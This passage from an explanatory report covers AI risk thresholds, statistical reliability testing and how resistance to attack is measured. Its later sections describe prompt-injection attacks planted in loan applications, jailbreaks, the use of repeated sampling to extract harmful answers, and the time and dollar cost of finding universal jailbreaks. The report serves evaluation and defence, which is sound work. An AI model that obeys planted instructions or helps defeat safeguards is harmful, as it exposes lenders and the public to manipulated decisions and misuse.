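The calculation depends on the estimate of 1,000 attempts and assumes that the assistant is no more likely to obey instructions that get past the filter than those the filter catches. A skilled attacker may write text that works against both the filter and the assistant. If the filter catches 95% of the attempts and the assistant obeys 30% of the 50 that get through, 15 decisions change, which is three times the tolerance, even though both indicators meet their thresholds.

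For frontier models, even the form of the equation is uncertain. Campos and colleagues suggest a Delphi survey, in which experts answer in several rounds and see one another's reasoning between rounds. The experts might say which hacking task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by 10 percentage points. The resulting threshold is measurable, but it still rests on the experts' opinion about what the task implies.

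### How developers' frameworks scored

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues assessed the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria derived from this scheme. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on each criterion would have scored 54%.

Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, and most companies used noncommittal phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. If a framework doesn't state a risk tolerance, readers can't tell whether its safeguards are strong enough, even if it describes them in detail.

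The percentages depend heavily on the scoring criteria. Both papers come from the same organisation, SaferAI, and share three authors, so a low score partly means that a company did not arrange its framework as SaferAI recommends. The assessment also measured whether a commitment was written down, and a company may do more or less than it has written. The finding about tolerance is more reliable because anyone can check whether a framework states the number.

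Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear explanation. Anthropic has since issued five new versions of its policy and now publishes a log of the changes. Before the largest change, in February 2026, Anthropic had committed to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to follow the recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful ones would set the pace.

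The same rewrite removed the prescribed lists of safeguards for future levels of capability, which Anthropic had found "overly rigid". Under the new version, developers should instead make a strong argument that the risk is low. In the terms of Campos and colleagues, the policy still specifies which capabilities call for action but is less definite about how good the safeguards must then be. However, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and must seek outside review of some of these reports.

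### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024. It feared that models able to advance AI development could speed up progress so much that the company couldn't evaluate the new risks. In March 2025 it split the threshold into two levels, one for models that could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work and one for models that could dramatically accelerate progress.

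Tests on short research tasks supplied some of the clearest evidence. While models failed at tasks that skilled people could do, Anthropic had good reason to say that the models couldn't replace its researchers. But a test saturates when models reach the top of its range, and it then can't be used to distinguish a good model from a much better one. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but said that ruling this out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

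Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, then beat the best human performance on every task in the suite, according to *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for the model. On one task, speeding up a piece of low-level code, its best speedup was 399-fold, compared with 190-fold for Opus 4.6. Anthropic still concluded that the model couldn't substitute for its researchers, especially senior ones, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. The scores no longer supported that conclusion, though they didn't refute it either, because a researcher's job is more than a series of short tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure in public models generally.

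Anthropic turned to other evidence, including a survey of staff who used the models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the resulting argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found it inadequate. The survey was small, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests.

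Meanwhile, Anthropic kept revising the threshold. The February version referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one. In April, Anthropic clarified that this meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, since readers could have taken it to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Under the version in force since 8 July, Anthropic considers the threshold met in either of two situations:

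- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
- It observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to the research. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

Doubling the rate is a demanding standard. If computing power and better algorithms together normally give a ninefold improvement in a year, Anthropic would need to see about an 81-fold improvement in one year, which would normally take two.

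The July revision addressed a case that the earlier wording left open, in which AI tools only make up for the loss of other sources of progress. Progress would then be much faster than without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because there would be little reason to expect acceleration. It says the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize".

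Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR partly disagreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. The reviewers accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. They had seen extensive internal data, whereas Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the risk report to work from in their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

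METR also estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had earlier, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably accounted for most of the increase (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's reviewers found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies do give it access to their models (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

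A range of 1.3 to 3 includes the threshold of 2, so whether the threshold counts as met depends on the burden of proof. The 2024 policy required Anthropic to show that its models were far enough below a threshold, which it could hardly have done with an estimate like METR's. Under the current wording, the threshold is met if Anthropic determines that it is, and an estimate this uncertain doesn't oblige Anthropic to do so.

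Anthropic did reach the threshold soon afterwards. In early November, it told investors in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it already had. On 9 November, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 said that this model did not meet the threshold. The next day, Anthropic amended the prospectus to say that the company had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. The words "observes or expects" allow a forecast to trigger the threshold before any measurement does.

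If a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must get an outside review of any risk report on it whose public version has been significantly redacted. The company does not have to stop development. It has promised to delay development only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

### Changing a threshold after the results are in

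Anthropic has given reasons for most of its revisions, and some are persuasive. In 2024 it stopped naming its tests in advance because fixed tests might miss new risks or signal danger too early, and because its most accurate tests kept changing. If a developer had permanently tied its threshold to the research tasks of 2024, any leading model would now cross it, whether or not that model could replace a researcher.

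Anthropic's change to its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons is more troubling. The Next Web reports that the old wording covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and the new wording covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to the August risk report, Anthropic's models may give relevant actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. This suggests that they might have met the old one. Anthropic says the revision better tracks the threat it is concerned about. That may be true, but the company made the change when its models were close to meeting the old threshold, and it had an interest in the outcome.

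In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz argues that a company should honour a threshold even when it thinks a particular crossing shouldn't count, because people hurrying towards a release will find rationalisations. He would let companies sometimes relax their rules, since otherwise they would write only lax ones, but he would demand much stronger grounds than companies do now, especially when a decision is pending.

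Anthropic's handling of the research threshold gives some support to both sides. It revised the threshold a week before the August report's assessment date, then reported that its models did not meet the revised version. But four months after the revision, shortly before selling shares to the public, it declared the threshold met, though it could have revised the definition again.

The lender could face the same temptation on a smaller scale. Suppose its test of 4,000 applications had found six serious errors, four of them on loans under £500, and someone proposed that errors on such small loans shouldn't count as serious. The new definition may be sensible, but nobody would have looked for it if the test had gone well. The lender should record the result under the old definition and ask someone outside the development team to approve the new one. It also needs a fresh sample, because staff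 based the new definition on the original 4,000 applications, which therefore can't provide independent evidence that the assistant meets the threshold under that definition.

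## Performance: how much a test result proves

Suppose the lender draws a fresh sample of 3,000 applications and the assistant makes no serious errors on them. The claim is about the applications that arrive next year, and an assistant that does make serious errors could have made none in this sample by chance. The lender needs to know how high the true rate of serious errors could be before a sample with none becomes implausible.

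### No errors in 3,000 applications

If the true rate of serious errors is p, the assistant avoids a serious error on any one application with probability 1 − p. If the applications are independent, meaning that an error on one doesn't change the chance of an error on another, it avoids serious errors on all n with probability (1 − p)^n. A run of 3,000 applications without a serious error would happen about 0.25% of the time at a true rate of 1 in 500, and 22% of the time at 1 in 2,000.

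By convention, testers rule out any rate at which a result this good had less than a 5% chance. The highest rate left is the one at which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper confidence bound. For 3,000 applications it is 0.0998%, just under the lender's limit of 1 in 1,000. The bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p. A claim ten times as strict therefore needs ten times as many applications.

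The 95% means that if many lenders tested many assistants this way, the bound would lie above the true rate at least 95% of the time. It doesn't mean that this particular assistant has a 95% chance of meeting the limit, because that chance also depends on how good the assistant was likely to be, judging by what was known before the test.

### When the assistant makes an error

If the assistant makes one serious error, the bound becomes the error rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing no more than one error. For 3,000 applications, that rate is about 0.16%, so the test does not support the claim.

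| Serious errors found | Upper bound, 3,000 applications | Upper bound, 4,000 applications | Applications needed to support the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.100% | 0.075% | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.158% | 0.119% | about 4,750 |
| 2 | 0.210% | 0.157% | about 6,300 |
| 3 | 0.258% | 0.194% | about 7,750 |

A lender that finds one error in 3,000 may want to check another 1,750 applications and declare success if they contain no more. But this gives a bad assistant two chances. One with a true rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 passes the first round 5% of the time and gets through on the second another 2.6% of the time, so the real risk of a wrong pass is 7.6%. The lender should fix the sample size and the permitted number of errors before it starts. (Repeating the whole test and reporting the best run does more damage, as a later section explains.)

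An assistant that meets the limit can still fail the test, so a small sample is enough only if the assistant is much better than the claim requires. An assistant with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000, half the limit, has a 78% chance of making at least one error in 3,000 applications and so failing. To give it roughly an 80% chance of passing, the lender would have to check about 19,400 applications and allow up to 12 errors.

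### Errors that the checkers miss

These figures all assume that the checkers notice every serious error. If they notice only 80%, a clean result on 3,000 applications shows that the rate of errors they notice is below 0.0998%. The bound on the true rate is 0.0998% divided by 0.8, or about 0.125%, which is too high to support the claim. The lender's original test of 4,000 would still support it, with a bound of 0.094%.

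The 80% catch rate is itself an estimate. If the lender measured it by planting 50 errors, of which the checkers caught 40, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 68%. The bound for 4,000 applications would then be about 0.11%, again too high. The lender could plant more errors, have a second person read each application, or enlarge the sample.

Checking is slow, so the lender might ask another AI model to grade the assistant's work on all 100,000 applications. Suppose the assistant makes 50 serious errors a year, and the grader flags 90% of them but also flags 1% of the applications that the assistant handled correctly. The grader then flags 45 real errors and about 1,000 false ones. Counting every flag as an error would give an error rate of just over 1%, about 20 times the true rate.

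Comparing one year with the next doesn't solve the problem. If the assistant's errors doubled to 100, the flags would rise from about 1,045 to 1,089. If the grader's false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 1.1%, the flags would increase by 100 with no change in the assistant. The lender could subtract the expected false alarms, but to estimate the number of errors to within about ten a year, it would have to measure the false-alarm rate on about 3.8 million applications it knew to be correct.

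The grader is more useful as a filter. People can read the 1,045 flagged applications and confirm the 45 errors. That leaves five errors among almost 99,000 unflagged applications, and rereading a few thousand at random would probably find none of them. The lender therefore has to plant errors to estimate the share the grader misses, and planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. A grader that runs on the same model as the assistant may misread the same smudged digit the assistant did.

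*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) describes a similar shift in ordinary software. Cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, so more of the doubt now concerns the "test oracle", which decides whether each output is correct.

### When the sample misleads

The formula also fails if the test items are related. Suppose the lender tests ten applications from each of 400 employers. The assistant's errors can cluster by employer, so ten successes with one payslip layout are weaker evidence than ten successes with different layouts. A common approximation divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of applications per employer and r is the correlation between errors at the same employer. With ten applications per employer and a correlation of 0.2, the 4,000 applications are equivalent to about 1,430 independent ones, and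 the bound rises from 0.075% to 0.21%.

Drawing every application separately and at random from the whole archive avoids this problem when estimating the archive's own error rate, but it doesn't protect the lender if a large employer changes its payslips next year. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) drops the assumption of independence and works with two unknowns, the chance that a run of the software fails and the chance that it fails given that the previous run failed. The two are equal if the runs are independent.

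A sample can also contain the wrong mix of cases. In the earlier example, the assistant met the limit only because photographs, which it misreads far more often than clean files, made up just 20% of applications. If that share rises to 22%, the overall error rate exceeds 1 in 1,000 even though the assistant hasn't changed.

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes estimating a separate failure rate for each situation, such as rain at night, and weighting the rates by how often each situation occurs. In a trial on software that detects pedestrians and other objects, this method exposed weak spots and gaps in the data that a single pooled rate had hidden. However, it needs a lot of data. Three conditions with two values each make eight situations, so 4,000 applications spread evenly over them leave 500 in each. Even with no errors, the upper bound on the failure rate in each situation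 is 0.6%, six times the lender's limit.

Finally, the result applies only to the version that the lender tested. If the supplier updates the model, even to repair a fault, the lender has no direct evidence about the new version. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, which may be far worse than the old one. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the repaired software for a long time without the fix causing a failure. The lender can rerun its archive with little effort, since it already has the correct readings. But developers who have studied the assistant's mistakes on those documents may have fixed only those mistakes, so the lender also needs documents the developers have never seen.

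### Failure rates too low to test

The aviation limit in the previous section, one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, is much more demanding than a limit of 1 in 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that met the aviation limit would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once. The requirement is reasonable because an aircraft has many such systems, but testing cannot show that a system meets it.

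In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long such a test would take. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing. The first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear with one copy under test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than this would take about three times as long, with no failures during the test.

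Even if developers fix faults as they find them and project the improvement forward, reaching the target can take far too long. Butler and Finelli projected the trend from an experiment in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as developers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The remaining faults take longer to find because the common ones show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

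Redundancy is another option, but two models' errors are unlikely to be independent, because documents that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. If the errors were independent, two models that each misread 1 application in 1,000 would both be wrong on the same application only once in a million. Littlewood and Strigini report that in experiments with separately written programs, redundancy improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply.

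They also describe the limit in terms of belief. An observer who starts with no opinion about a system, and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, should give it a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. To give it a 50% chance of running for a billion hours without failing, the observer would need to have already seen it do so for a billion hours. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants to give the system a 50% chance of lasting a million must essentially have believed before the test that it would last that long.

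The lender has an advantage over aircraft engineers because its assistant could process a year's applications in far less than a year. Butler and Finelli note that tests can run much faster than real use when a system receives inputs rarely and handles them quickly. But someone must still decide whether each reading was right. If that takes 15 minutes, checking 3,000 applications takes 750 hours. A limit of one in a million would need about 3 million applications, which is more than 400 years of work for one person.

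According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing but recognises that it can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. In their 2011 paper, Littlewood and Strigini complain that some people used their argument about the limits of testing to defend certifying aircraft software without any probabilistic evidence. They also deny having set a universal limit on what testing can show, since that depends on the system, the budget and the other evidence available. When the evidence falls short, they want regulators to say so and decide openly whether to accept the risk.

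Some AI developers face the same gap. To support Buhl and colleagues' limit of 1 in 10 million a year by observation alone, they would need about 30 million years without a catastrophe.

### How many miles self-driving cars need

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, applied the same formula to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to demonstrate its safety relative to that rate and the much higher rates for injuries and crashes.

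| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The rate is no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The size of the rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than the human one, if it is really 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

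A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. At the time, Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove that the cars caused fewer deaths by test-driving them before release.

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has since driven almost that first distance. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to its safety data. They were involved in about 180 crashes with injuries, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. About 3 crashes caused a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 human drivers would have had.

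The gap is wide enough to be convincing, even though three is a small number. By the method used for the lender, three crashes are compatible with a long-run average of up to 7.75, which is only 13% of 58. Kalra and Paddock calculated their larger distances for cars 20% safer than people, and a much bigger improvement takes far fewer miles to detect.

An outside study of about 50 million driverless miles by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, reached a similar conclusion. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers had, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. According to TechSpot, the study covers 2021 to 2024, and the overall rates were 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's crash rate ranged from 76% lower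 than human drivers' in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. The reduction in San Francisco was only 35%, which Streetsblog (2026) suggests may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo's headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record of no deaths over that distance would be only borderline evidence that the cars are at least as safe on this measure. One death would raise the distance needed to show this from 275 million to about 435 million miles.

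It also matters which deaths count. In August 2026 a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police cited in CBS News's *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's data does not include Dallas, but the company counts crashes in the five areas its data covers regardless of fault.

The comparison with human drivers has the same weaknesses as the lender's. Human drivers fail to report many crashes, and Waymo corrects for this in its figures for all injuries but not in those for serious injuries, so it may understate its advantage on serious injuries. Its benchmark leaves out freeways and doesn't adjust for the time of day. None of the cities gets much snow. Waymo is now on the sixth generation of its driving system, so a total built up over several years covers more than one version of the system.

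In January, Zipper (2026) argued in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the question was open. That claim is now hard to defend for injuries on these cities' streets, but it is still fair for deaths and for roads unlike those Waymo has driven.

A system can also have a good crash record and a known hazard. In June 2026, a recall covered nearly 4,000 Waymo cars after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites, as Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*.

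Kalra and Paddock's main point still holds, because Waymo gathered most of this evidence by carrying passengers. The company says it uses a safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough, and uses the crash data afterwards to check that process. Before Waymo carried its first passenger, the safety case had to rest on other evidence, because the company had not yet driven hundreds of millions of miles.

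### Adding evidence from before the test

A Bayesian analysis can include that other evidence. The assessor starts with a prior, which gives a probability for each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. Choosing the prior is difficult because an engineer may have good grounds for thinking that a system probably meets its design goal, but no grounds for the exact probabilities the analysis requires. A prior chosen for convenience can lead to more confidence than the evidence supports.

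In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence can support. The method then uses the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the claim the least support. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies it to self-driving cars, combining road tests with evidence from design and verification.

The lender might have designed its assistant to make no more than 1 serious error in 10,000 applications, and have evidence from the design that makes it 80% sure of having succeeded. The least favourable prior consistent with this belief puts 80% of the probability on a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 20% just above the limit of 1 in 1,000. After n applications without an error, the probability that the assistant meets the limit is at least

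θ(1 − ε)^n ÷ [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Here θ is the prior confidence (80%), ε is the design goal and p is the limit. The table shows how long an error-free run must be to raise this probability to 95%. For the cars, the limit is the human death rate of 2013 and the design goal is a tenth of that rate.

| Prior confidence that the system meets its design goal | Applications without a serious error | Miles without a death |
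| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 3,270 | 300 million |
| 70% | 2,330 | 214 million |
| 80% | 1,730 | 159 million |
| 90% | 830 | 76 million |

An assessor who starts at 50% needs slightly more testing than the ordinary formula requires, partly because this 95% is the probability that the claim is true, which the confidence bound does not give. For an assessor who starts at 90%, the testing needed falls by almost three quarters. This helps the lender, but it does little for a requirement that is thousands of times beyond what anyone can test.

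The saving also depends on the assistant making no errors in the test. The lender's stated belief is consistent with a prior that puts the 80% on an error rate of zero and the rest on rates above the limit. Under that prior, a single error rules out the zero rate and leaves only the rates above the limit, so the guaranteed confidence falls to zero. To recover any confidence, the lender would have to justify a further belief, such as a minimum error rate for assistants of this kind.

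Much therefore depends on where the prior confidence comes from. It can't come from the test itself, or the lender would count the same applications twice. For conventional software it might come from checking the design and the code, but according to the 2020 paper, machine learning rules out most established methods of this kind, which makes operational testing more important. Prior confidence could also come from a track record. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a team that starts with no opinion of its development process and sees it succeed in all of n attempts should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight successes in a row. The lender would have had to check about 30,000 applications for each of those eight earlier assistants, without finding a serious error, to establish with 95% confidence that it had met the goal of 1 in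 10,000.

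## Security: measuring resistance to attack

The lender can estimate the assistant's rate of reading errors from a random sample, because nobody designs payslips to confuse the reader and next year's applicants won't look for the documents that the assistant handles worst. The lender can't estimate resistance to planted instructions this way, because attackers search for text that works, try again when it fails and adapt to what they learn.

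Suppose testers try 100 planted texts. One changes the assistant's decision every time and the other 99 never do, so the average success rate is 1%. But an attacker who finds the working text can use only that text and share it with others, after which nearly every attack succeeds, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

### What to state with an attack success rate

An attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that succeed, under stated rules for the attacker and for what counts as success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, recommend writing those rules down as a threat model, which defines success, the attackers' goals, and the resources and information they can use. The lender's threat model might look like this.

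| What to state | The lender's test |
| --- | --- |
| Attacker's goal | Get approval for a loan that the lender would otherwise decline or refer |
| Knowledge and access | Testers know the lending rules and can practise on the underlying model, but can't see how the filter works |
| Attempts | 300, each with a different planted text |
| Time | Two weeks for three testers |
| System | The current version of the assistant, with the filter on |
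| Success | The assistant recommends approval with the planted text but not without it |
| Judge | A loan officer from outside the testing team |

The row on access matters if the lender licenses a widely available model, because attackers can then practise on that model without the lender noticing. Testers who could only submit applications would have less access than those attackers.

Success is fairly easy to judge here if the officer compares several runs with the text to several without it, to allow for chance variation.

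Developers of general-purpose models have more trouble agreeing on what counts as a jailbreak, an attack that bypasses a model's safeguards, for example to get help with a cyberattack. In June 2026 a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

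Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. The scale rates a jailbreak by how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily attackers can turn it into a working attack and how easily they can discover it. On this scale, a jailbreak that led a model to find the software flaw Log4Shell would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. Today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw, but an attack success rate would count it as one success in both cases.

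### Why published rates are hard to compare

An attack success rate often measures the share of goals that attackers achieve, not the share of attempts that succeed. If an attacker tries 50 times to get one harmful answer and gets it once, the rate may therefore be 100% in one paper and 2% in another.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a study by Huang and colleagues, which reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival against the same model. Huang's method drew 392 responses to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while the rival drew only one response. If each response has a 1% chance of success, 392 responses have a 98% chance of including at least one success.

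They also tested repetition alone. They sent 160 requests from another study to a small Llama 2 model, without any attack technique, and sampled 50 responses to each at a setting that makes the output more random. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the study that supplied the requests, the best of 17 attack techniques had scored 88% on the same model, and most had scored below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but repetition may explain much of the success credited to attack techniques.

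Some of those 160 "harmful" requests were also harmless. One asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. A model that answers the other nine gets a worse score without having done anything clearly wrong.

A judge's mistakes can also make equally vulnerable systems look different. Suppose attacks really succeed half the time against two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. If its mistakes are mostly false alarms for one system and mostly missed successes for the other, the measured success rates could be 60% and 46%.

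When a model is well defended, false alarms can account for its entire measured attack success rate. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, had people check an automated judge's verdicts on 100 responses from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The judge had flagged two responses as successful attacks, but the reviewers found none.

### How persistence changes the odds

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability

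1 − (1 − p)^K

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Suppose the lender's testers make their 300 attempts and never change a decision. By the zero-failure formula used for reading errors, the chance of success per attempt is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. An attacker who tries 100 times could still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To show that this chance is below 5%, the testers would need about 5,800 attempts without a success.

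The bound also applies only to attackers like these testers. A more skilled attacker may have a better chance on each attempt, and one who learns from failures will do better than the formula predicts. The lender can reduce K by accepting only three applications a year from each person, which would cut the 63% to about 3%. But someone with a supply of stolen identities could still apply more often.

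OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers planted instructions like those the lender faces. The average share of these attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the attackers' success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. Over 100 independent attempts at those average rates, the chance of at least one success would fall from 98% to 19%.

OpenAI generated attacks for training with the same automated approach it used for this test, so the model may do worse against attackers who work differently. For jailbreaks, OpenAI also tested the model against attackers it had kept out of training, which could adapt over several turns. It reports those results by the number of attempts an attacker gets, and the model passes at n attempts only if it resists all n. This is more useful to a reviewer than a single average because the reviewer can look up the result for the number of attempts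 a real attacker might make.

### The worst type of attack

Averaging over types of attack can hide a weakness in the same way. The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested two Claude models with four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests in *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026). Almost all the fixed attacks that disguised the request failed, and most successful attacks adapted to the model's answers. If three types of attack against the lender succeed 0.1% of the time and a fourth succeeds 8% of the time, the average is about 2%, but an attacker who knows this will use only the fourth.

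The lender should therefore report the worst result as well as the average. However, the worst of many results is partly bad luck. If 20 types of attack all have a true success rate of 1% and testers try each one 50 times, there is an 85% chance that at least one type will succeed in 4% or more of its attempts. Testers can check by making fresh attempts with the type that looked worst.

Comparisons over time also need a fixed judge. The Italian study first counted an attack as successful if at least two of three judging models agreed. A later version, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), required four out of five and applied this rule to every model it tested. If the researchers had applied the new rule only to the newest model, that model might have looked safer because the rule for counting a success was stricter.

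### Hours of expert effort

Another way to measure resistance is to record how long a skilled attacker takes to succeed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. The Institute's testers searched each for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests, in this case about biological weapons and similar misuse. They took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the earlier system, but had to develop a new attack for the later one, which took more than seven hours.

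The UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations, but one pair of unnamed systems is weak evidence for that claim. Suppose a jailbreak is equally likely to be found at any moment during an attack. Two equally well-defended systems would then show a gap this large in this direction about 2% of the time, so luck probably doesn't explain all of it. But on the same assumption, a single result of seven hours is compatible with an average of about 2 to 280 hours, so the figure of 40 is very uncertain.

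The Institute also found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. *State of Jailbreaks*, by its researcher Davies (2025), reports that some providers' latest models took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. It also reports that getting a model to help with biological misuse could take five hours when other harmful requests took 10 minutes, and that open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models were not noticeably harder to attack. The Institute attributes the differences mostly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

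GPT-5.5 was released in 2026. The Decoder reports that the Institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for it, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. The earlier test took seven hours, but it was about biology, so the shorter time doesn't show that defences got worse.

The time experts need to break a system is easier to relate to a real attacker than a percentage is. But it depends on who the experts are, and testers who have already broken ten similar systems may work faster on the next.

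### The cost of the first success

Timm and colleagues at the nonprofit FAR.AI estimate the cost in dollars. They combined 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, into 1,500 fixed attacks, 1,000 at random and 500 with guidance from an experienced attacker. They called an attack universal if it produced usable help with at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

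The cost of finding a universal attack is roughly the price of one attempt, multiplied by the number of attacks tried before one proves universal and the number of attempts needed to test each attack. An attacker can save money by first trying each attack on eight requests and testing it further only if it succeeds on at least half of them.

In July 2026, a team found universal jailbreaks at an average cost of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by the same method, if one exists, would cost more than $14,000.

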